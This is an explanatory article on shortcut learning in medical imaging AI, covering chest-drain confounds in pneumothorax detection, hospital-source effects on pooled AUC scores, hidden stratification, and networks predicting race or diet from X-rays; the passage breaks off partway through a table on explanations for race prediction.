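# Shortcut learning in medical imaging AI, and what benchmarks and attention maps can show about it

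## How imaging models are trained and scored, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning in medical imaging occurs when a model learns to rely on something that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. The usual example is a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. Doctors treat it by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore also show a drain, and a model can score well by finding the drain.

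Such a model misses the patients who most need it, those whose lung has just collapsed and who have not yet been diagnosed or treated. Their X-rays show no drain because the drain is part of the treatment.

### From an X-ray to a probability

Most models in this literature are classifiers, which take an image and return a number for each finding. The image goes in as a grid of brightness values, usually after being shrunk. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used images of 320 by 320 pixels. Successive layers of small filters turn the grid into measurements of edges, textures and larger patterns. For each finding, a last layer computes a weighted sum of these measurements, z. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability of the finding. The *CheXpert* network gives 14 such probabilities at once.

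Training sets the weights. Each training image carries a label y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For a sick patient, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The training program takes a small batch of images, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves it slightly, and repeats with the next batch. The loss formula doesn't account for which image features the model used, so training reinforces a filter that responds to plastic tubing as much as one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung if both lower the loss equally.

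Few networks are trained from scratch. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, started with a network trained to classify everyday photographs and continued training it on X-rays. A newer approach uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, as a fixed encoder and trains only a small classifier on its output. Shortcut learning can still occur. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that if the encoder's output reveals a non-disease feature that correlates with the label, nothing in the small classifier's training discourages it from using that feature.

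### Why a marker can beat a faint sign

Suppose a hospital X-rays 100 patients with a lung disease and 100 without it. Most of the sick patients lie on one ward, where the staff put a small metal marker on the film. The disease itself leaves only a faint shadow, visible in 60 of the sick patients, and harmless variation produces a similar shadow in 20 of the healthy ones. (The numbers are invented.)

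| Patients | Marker on the film | Faint shadow visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sick | 90 | 60 |
| 100 healthy | 10 | 20 |

A model that outputs 0.5 for every film has an average loss of 0.69. Using only the shadow, which is the real sign of disease, can lower the loss to 0.61 at best. Using only the marker can lower it much further, to 0.33, if the model outputs 0.9 for every marked film and 0.1 for every other.

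A network can use both the marker and the shadow. Suppose the two occur independently among the sick, and also among the healthy. Then 44 patients have the marker and no shadow, of whom 36 are sick, and 24 have the shadow and no marker, of whom 6 are sick. The best possible model therefore assigns the first group an 82% probability of being sick and the second group 25%. This ranking is correct for the training data, even though only the second group has visible evidence of disease.

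The marker is a confound, which is a feature associated with the disease label in a dataset for reasons other than the disease's appearance. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so the marker becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. Anyone with the right records can find a confound by counting how often the feature appears with each label, but showing that a model uses it as a shortcut takes an experiment on the model.

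Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared training methods on three datasets and found that how much a model relied on a confound depended on how strongly the confound was associated with the label. Kina and Petersen explain this by the tendency of ordinary training to match a model's average output in each recognisable group to the disease rate in that group. Here, those rates are 90% for marked films and 10% for the rest. When the disease rates differ only because of how the hospital works, the model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

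### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Someone must choose a threshold to turn a probability into a yes or no. Sensitivity is then the share of sick patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. In the invented hospital, flagging every marked film gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Flagging every shadow gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%.

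Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so researchers often report the area under the curve that plots this trade-off (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The marker alone gives an AUC of 0.90, and the shadow alone gives 0.70.

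An average AUC can hide poor performance on the patients for whom detection matters most. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a chest X-ray classifier. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already under treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap in the same direction, with an AUC of 0.85 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

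A 2026 experiment by Kina and Petersen makes it much less likely that a gap like this arises simply because collapsed lungs with drains are easier to see. They trained a DenseNet, the same kind of network, on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They then tested it separately on images where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and on images with only one of the two. The AUC was 0.995 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. If the model merely had difficulty detecting the disease, its AUC on the second set would be near 0.5. Instead, it gave a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain about three times in four.

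Two medical foundation models with frozen encoders did better on the same test but showed the same pattern. MedSigLIP fell from 0.89 to 0.57 and MedImageInsight from 0.90 to 0.64. With only 100 test images, differences in the second decimal are unreliable, but these drops are far too large to be noise.

### Internal and external tests

Developers score a model on images it was not trained on. Zech and colleagues, for example, set aside 20% of the patients at two of their hospitals for testing. This is an internal test because the images come from hospitals that also supplied the training data. An external test uses images from other hospitals.

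An internal test at the invented hospital cannot reveal that the model relies on the marker, because the new films carry it in the same proportions and the AUC is again 0.90. At a hospital that marks half of its sick patients and half of its healthy ones, the marker-only model's AUC would drop to 0.5.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues made this argument in general form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern. When the positions no longer followed it, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location rather than shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all give the right answer on pictures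 that follow the original pattern, so testing on such pictures, however many, cannot show which one a network uses. Collecting more data does not help by itself, since a larger dataset usually has the same biases.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. That definition is a little too narrow for medicine. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that looks for drains may perform quite well at other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warned of this problem after finding that internal and external data can contain the same shortcuts. Although a drop on an external test is a reason to suspect a shortcut, a good external score does not rule one out.

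Many models are never tested on external data. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

### The public X-ray collections

Four public collections of chest X-rays turn up again and again in this research.

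| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 224,316 | 65,240 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante | over 160,000 | about 67,000 |

Almost all the labels for these images come from radiologists' written reports rather than from someone looking at the images. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, ran text-mining software over the reports to find eight diseases, and soon extended the list to 14 findings, which gave the collection its present name. For CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that marks each mention of a finding in a report as positive, negative or uncertain. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database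 of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, released the reports themselves, and the collection's 14 labels come from running the CheXpert program on them, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the reports by hand, then trained a neural network on those to label the rest.

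The labels in these collections therefore usually come from a program that processed radiologists' written reports, and they contain errors. CheXpert's test set is an exception because five radiologists labelled its 500 studies.

### Where confounds come from

How ill a patient is affects how the X-ray is taken. Patients who can stand usually have it in the radiology department, with the beam passing from back to front (the PA view). For those who cannot, staff bring a portable machine to the bed and take the image from front to back (AP). The view is therefore a clue to the patient's condition. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR are portable AP films. The AP view also makes the heart look larger than it is, and Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on too few AP films may mistake this effect for an enlarged heart.

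Machines also burn text into X-rays, such as the side of the body or the time. Johnson and colleagues removed names and dates from MIMIC-CXR, but their reviewers still found notes such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Networks do use such text. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise the direction of a frontal X-ray, and its accuracy fell significantly when they removed the text from the test images.

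Treatment also leaves traces in images. In CheXpert, 56% of the training studies have a positive label for support devices, a category that includes tubes, lines and pacemakers. A device often stays in place after the problem it was meant to treat has resolved. For example, Wang and colleagues print a sample report that describes a chest tube still in place and no pneumothorax.

When images come from different hospitals, both the scanners and the patients differ. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were also 16 years older on average. Ranking every image by its hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Similar problems occur in other types of medical imaging. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal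 Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of an MRI scanner and surgeons' ink on photographs of skin among the features that other studies have found models using.

The worst case arises when a dataset's positive and negative images come from different sources, as they did for many developers working with X-rays early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the label, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this "near worst-case confounding".

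### Models that write text

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question or an instruction, and produces text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities that depend on the image, the prompt and the text already written. Training data can combine labels and free-text reports. For example, the chest X-ray model *CXR-LLaVA* (2025) was trained on 374,881 images with labels and 217,699 with free-text reports. The training loss is usually cross-entropy again, applied to the next token, so training rewards anything that helps predict that token, and much of a radiology report is predictable without the image. A vision-language model can therefore go wrong by hardly using the image, as well as by using the wrong part of it, as a classifier can. When it hardly uses the image, its output lacks grounding, which is the dependence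 of an output on the image evidence for the finding it names.

### Three separate claims

Papers and product announcements tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that the model scores well. Its AUC on a test set establishes this for patients and hospitals like those in the test set.

The second claim is that the model uses the evidence of disease in the image. The drain experiments show that the first claim can hold even when a model relies heavily on a shortcut. That reliance can be partial, since the classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined still reached 0.77 without drains to go by, well above guessing. Supporting the second claim requires separating the disease from the features that usually accompany it and checking which of them the model's output follows.

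The third claim is that the model helps patients. Whether it does depends on things outside the model, such as who sees the output, when they see it and what they would have done without it. A classifier could find every collapsed lung from the lung alone and still change nobody's treatment if the emergency room doctor had already found them all.

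## Comparing scores across hospitals and patient groups

The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to score a trained model again on different patients, either from another hospital or from one group within the same hospital. Researchers can do this with existing test data, without examining the network's internals or altering an image. But an AUC can fall for reasons other than a shortcut, and pooling patients from several hospitals can raise it without the model reading X-rays any better.

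### A pneumonia model at three hospital systems

In 2018 Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained one DenseNet on the NIH images, another on the Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They tested all three on new patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and on the Indiana images, which they used only for external testing. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

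| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two single-hospital models scored significantly lower at the other's hospital than at its own. Neither scored significantly lower at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are imprecise. For example, the NIH model's 95% confidence interval at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

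The joint model scored 0.931 on its internal test, which pooled patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 at Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did no worse at Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the model performs worse at a new hospital, and the pooled score still needs explaining because it is well above the score for either hospital alone.

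### How a pooled score can beat every hospital's own score

Pneumonia was present in 14,515 of Mount Sinai's 42,396 films and 1,353 of the NIH's 112,120. Suppose a rule ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai film a high score and every NIH film a low one. Its AUC is the probability that a random film with pneumonia from the combined collection scores higher than a random film without it, counting ties as half.

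The sick film comes from Mount Sinai with probability 14,515/15,868, or 0.915. The healthy film comes from the NIH with probability 110,767/138,648, or 0.799. When both of these happen, the rule ranks the pair correctly. When the two films come from the same hospital, they tie and count half. Therefore

$$\text{AUC} = 0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) = 0.857$$

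Zech and colleagues measured a slightly different value for this rule, 0.861, because they used only the test patients. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet it scores higher than both single-hospital models do on their own internal tests.

The same bookkeeping explains the joint model. The shares below come from the full collection.

| Sick film from | Healthy film from | Share of all pairs | Hospital-only rule | Joint model |
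|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | always right | about 0.98 for the two mixed rows together |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | always wrong | (as above) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | tie | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | tie | 0.733 |

A pooled AUC is the average of these rows, weighted by their shares. Since the joint model reached 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, it must have ranked the mixed pairs correctly about 98% of the time. Mixed pairs make up three quarters of the total, but doctors never have to judge them. A doctor at Mount Sinai has to tell that hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones, and the joint model did this almost exactly as well (0.805) as the model trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.802).

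Pooling the test sets also inflates specificity. With the threshold set to detect 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set, the joint model correctly classified 71% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled set, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at the NIH.

However, a pooled score above every hospital's own score does not prove that a model learned to use the hospital as a clue. The model trained only on Mount Sinai films also did better on the pooled set (0.862) than on either part of it (0.802 and 0.717). Its pneumonia training included no NIH films, so it could not have learned from that training that pneumonia is rarer at the NIH. It probably gave higher scores to films from Mount Sinai, where patients were sicker. Telling these two explanations apart requires an experiment.

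### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals, and trained and tested a new model on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC (both hospitals) | AUC at Indiana |
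|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had the extra pneumonia. When the NIH had it, the pooled AUC rose to 0.849, but it should have fallen if Mount Sinai's films received higher scores for some unrelated reason. The models must therefore have learned the link between hospital and disease from their training data. They did not rely on it completely. If the test patients had the same mix as the training patients, a rule using only the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76 in the most imbalanced groups, well below what the models achieved.

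The Indiana column is weaker evidence. The fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is what we would expect if the models had relied on features that identify the hospital instead of features of the lungs, but the two confidence intervals overlap considerably. The paper's significance tests compare each model's Indiana score with its own inflated internal score.

A model can use the hospital as a clue only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of each film, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 films from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal letters that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right helped, but the network did not need them. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty,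 so cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source. The team suspected that the network was also using subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Another network learned to tell departments apart within one hospital, sorting Mount Sinai's portable films into inpatient wards and emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the films that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the emergency department's films were archived with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, but knowing the department would barely have helped a pneumonia model. By the same calculation from the paper's counts, a rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, because the two rates are fairly close and most of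 the films come from the wards. Even when a network identifies a confound perfectly, how much the confound can inflate its score depends on how unevenly the disease is distributed across it.

### Hidden groups within one diagnosis

Testing group by group within one hospital's data avoids some of the problems of comparing hospitals, such as different labelling rules, but it is hard to know which groups to test. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where one label covers several distinct but unlabelled kinds of patient, and the average hides a bad result on one of them. They tried three ways of finding such groups.

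One way to find patient groups for whom a model does worse is to list the groups in advance and have an expert label the test set by group. A model from Adelaide for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, which showed that the model caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. This method can't reveal poor performance in groups the expert didn't list.

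An expert can also look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the team found the problem with undrained pneumothoraces. However, the expert can easily miss a rare group.

A third method is to have a program search for the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the network's internal measurements of each pneumothorax image to group similar images, then compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. A researcher who didn't know about the drain problem might have noticed it by examining these groups. The same program failed to separate the groups that mattered in a set of bone X-rays.

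Later work has not settled how to search for groups where a network fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a problem with grouping images by the network's own measurements. Training pushes a network to discard variation that does not help it predict the label, so the measurements may not capture a difference in image quality that causes errors. Sorting patients by what the hospital recorded can also miss failures. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures do not always match the records available to developers.

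Even in a well-chosen group, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four reasons why a model may do badly on a group: the group is rare, its labels are poor, its signs of disease are subtle, or it lacks a confound that the other patients have. Only the last involves a shortcut. In their bone X-ray example, a model trained to separate normal from abnormal films had an AUC of 0.98 for films with metal hardware and 0.76 for films with worn joints. The original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, and the signs of wear are subtle, so these two problems could explain the lower score without a shortcut.

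A model can also do worse on a subgroup just because that subgroup is rare in the training data. In a test on everyday photographs, the team removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training data of a model trained to recognise marine mammals. Its accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 points on dolphins.

### Drains in sick and healthy patients

The original pneumothorax study split only the sick patients by drain, which leaves out the false alarms that a drain can cause in people without a pneumothorax. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded tubes in people with and without a pneumothorax. They used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a university hospital in Munich. Of the 677 patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a tube in the chest, compared with 13% of the 2,302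 without a pneumothorax.

The team, which included staff of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, tested three of the company's prototypes and CheXNet, a well-known classifier trained on ChestX-ray14. One prototype, also trained on ChestX-ray14, had an AUC of 0.726 overall, 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. It could not distinguish undrained pneumothoraces from healthy lungs with a tube, but its AUC reached 0.856 when only the sick patients had tubes.

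The paper's counts make it unlikely that the undrained cases were smaller and harder to see. The gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 41% of the undrained cases and 40% of the drained ones, and over 2 cm in 32% and 28%, respectively. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes the same weakness in CheXNet, which did poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and better as the proportion with tubes rose.

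The last Siemens prototype did much better, with an AUC of 0.877 overall, 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without. Rueckel and colleagues credit the training data, in which someone had outlined the pneumothorax on every positive film, so that the network learned where the disease was as well as whether it was present. The outlines may well have helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from those of other changes in the training data. This prototype's data also came from more hospitals, and about 3% of it came from the Munich hospital itself, including films of healthy patients with tubes.

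One commercial product, Annalise CXR, seems to have avoided the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested it on 2,557 studies labelled by three chest radiologists. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The developers had trained it to report 124 findings, and they suggest that learning the drain as a separate finding kept the model from confusing it with the disease. Patient position was the only one of the four features they examined that they had not labelled for training, and the lowest AUC, 0.968, was for patients who were not upright. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

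The company paid for the study and employed most of its authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. For the drain analysis, the researchers removed everyone with a drain, whether or not they had a pneumothorax. A high score on the remaining patients is good evidence that the model can find a pneumothorax without help from a drain, but it doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms in patients with a drain whose lungs have re-expanded. The test set contained about 170 people with a drain and no pneumothorax, so the company could have run the crossed comparison.

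Products have changed since 2021, and the obvious follow-up is to compare the current products' results for patients with and without a drain, among both the sick and the healthy. Recent tests group patients in other ways.

- Nine tools with the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, read the same 394 X-rays for a team led from Oxford. As reported by Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%. The advance figures had no breakdown by drain, so a buyer could not tell which patients the weaker tools were missing.
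- Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested another CE-marked product on 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria, with CT scans to confirm the findings. It caught 90% of the pneumothoraces. There were only 21 of them, too few to compare hospitals reliably, let alone to split again by drain. The researchers had only the product's yes-or-no answers, which ruled out calculating an AUC.
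- For a 2026 test of a commercial pneumothorax detector, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, researchers compared X-rays of patients lying down with CT scans. They left out 22 of 136 affected lungs because doctors had put in a tube between the two scans. That removes some of the newly placed tubes from the sick group, but it is not a comparison of scores with and without one.

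These tests show that products differ greatly in how many pneumothoraces they miss, but not whether any product still depends on drains.

### Matching patients on everything but the fracture

Splitting by one feature works only if someone already suspects that feature. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tried to balance many features at once. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The test set contained 207 films with a fracture, which they compared with several selections of films without one.

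Badgeley and colleagues first picked the unfractured films at random. Next they picked films from patients of similar age and sex, then from patients who were also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls. Finally, they also matched what they call hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUCs below are from the published paper, and the counts are from the 2018 preprint.

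| Unfractured films matched on | AUC | Fractures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The fractures were the same in every row, and the model flagged about three quarters of them each time. But false alarms rose from 23% to 63%, although the threshold barely moved. The model was giving high scores to people who had no fracture but shared circumstances with hip fracture patients, such as a fall or an X-ray on a particular machine.

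The hospital variables alone, with no image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image model's 0.78, and adding the image to them did not help. Matching on age and sex revealed almost none of this. Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public collections lacked the scanner and hospital variables, which is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat the analysis on public data.

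The model was not strong. To compare many models quickly, the researchers shrank the films to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each to ten numbers before making predictions, which could easily erase a hairline crack. They also used software to extract the fracture labels from doctors' notes. If a model can barely detect the fracture, its predictions will depend mostly on the circumstances surrounding the film.

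They then ran the same matching test on the Adelaide hip fracture model, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. That model first finds the hip joint and then examines it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its developers had checked many of the labels by hand. Its patients also all came from an emergency department, where fewer variables were recorded and those variables had weaker links to fracture, so matching was a weaker test of this model. Still, a score of 0.99 on matched patients means that the model could depend only slightly on the variables the team matched.

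Reliance on patient variables can cause problems even when a model is used only at the hospital where it was trained. A doctor who already knows that a patient has fallen counts the fall twice when reading a high score that partly reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took the overlap into account. The loss is small, but a doctor might weigh the evidence less consistently than a formula does.

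### Other reasons for a fall, and confounds that travel

When a score drops at a new hospital, differences in the labels or the patients may be the cause. In the study by Zech and colleagues, software labelled a Mount Sinai film as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, whereas people labelled Indiana's reports by hand. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and all of Indiana's were outpatients. A model that used only the lungs could score differently in two such places, and could score higher at the new hospital if the labels there were more accurate.

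Case difficulty also affects scores. The best Munich prototype had an AUC of 0.877 for all one-sided pneumothoraces and up to 0.966 for those wider than 2 cm. A trade report, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI shines in ‘real-world’ setting*, describes an FDA-approved tool whose AUC rose to 0.93 when researchers counted only moderate and large cases. The same model will therefore score lower at a hospital that sees more small pneumothoraces, even without a confound.

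Sometimes researchers check the likely causes and still cannot explain why a model's score fell. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, tested a model on 5,893 newer patients at the University of Chicago, the same institution that had supplied its training images. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. New variants of the virus and vaccination did not appear to explain the fall, since the AUC was still only 0.66 among new patients from the same period as the original test and 0.67 among the unvaccinated. Disease severity did not differ significantly between the two test sets, and age and sex did not fully explain the fall either. The team suggested overfitting and poor generalisation as possible causes, but these do little more than restate the result.

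Comparisons between patient groups have the same problem because the groups overlap. A mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, adjusted for several patient and image features together. After adjustment, distorted breast tissue still raised the risk of a missed abnormality, but race and breast density were not significantly associated with misses. Someone who compared miss rates one group at a time could attribute a difference to race when it comes from the kind of abnormality.

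A steady score can also mislead, because confounds can carry over to new hospitals, as they did for the COVID-19 models. Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia model might learn to give higher scores to portable films, since very ill patients everywhere have their X-rays taken in bed. Such a model could pass an external test but be of little use to a doctor who already knows the patient is in bed.

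The Munich data allow an estimate of how well a program could score using only a confound shared across hospitals. A program that detected chest tubes perfectly and called every tube a pneumothorax would flag 507 of the 677 patients with a one-sided pneumothorax and clear 2,009 of the 2,302 without one, for an AUC of 0.81. At the same hospital, CheXNet and the Siemens prototype trained on public images without outlines reached at most 0.778. A perfect tube detector from Bethesda would therefore have scored higher in Munich than either pneumothorax model, while missing all 170 pneumothorax patients who had not yet received a tube.

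## Predicting race, diet or scanner from an image

Comparing scores between groups only works if someone has recorded the right groups. Another approach is to test what information the images contain. Researchers train a network to predict something an X-ray should not reveal, such as the patient's diet or race, much as Zech and colleagues trained one to recognise the hospital. If the network succeeds, the images contain a clue that a diagnostic model could also learn. It has been much harder to establish whether a diagnostic model uses that clue.

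### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained small, standard neural networks (ResNet18) to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. They had over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Some coverage, including ZME Science's, wrongly reported these figures as accuracies of 73% and 63%.

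Knee X-rays do not show what patients drink, but according to ZME Science, networks used them to identify the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. Drinking habits differ between such groups, so a network can predict them better than chance by recognising the group. If 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men avoided beer (invented numbers), a network that recognised sex perfectly and scored patients only by sex, with every woman high and every man low, would have an AUC of 0.65 for avoiding beer.

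Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the team's attempts to remove confounds, such as the clinic and the maker of the X-ray machine, were only marginally successful because the networks learned other patterns instead. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

This is an unusually clear demonstration of shortcut learning, because beer leaves no known sign in a knee. It is weaker evidence about a model trained to detect arthritis, which does have visible signs. The researchers make the same point, writing that a network's ability to spot such variables "merely establishes potential". The result matters most for studies that claim to have discovered something new in a scan. An AUC of 0.7 for a surprising trait is weak evidence of new biology until someone has ruled out the clinic, the machine, the year and the patient's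 sex as explanations.

### Race, and the explanations that failed

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell this from an X-ray. On three large chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University), networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 on external ones. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

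The team then tested possible explanations one at a time. In some tests, they tried to predict race from the suspected cause alone, without an image. In others, they removed it from the images and checked whether the network could still predict race.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Disease labels alone | at most 0.61 |
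| Different diseases | Images of patients with no finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Denser bones | Images with the brightest areas clipped | 0.96 and 0.94 |
| Breast density and age | Both, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Several causes together | Age, sex, disease and body size, without the image | 0.64 to 0.65 |

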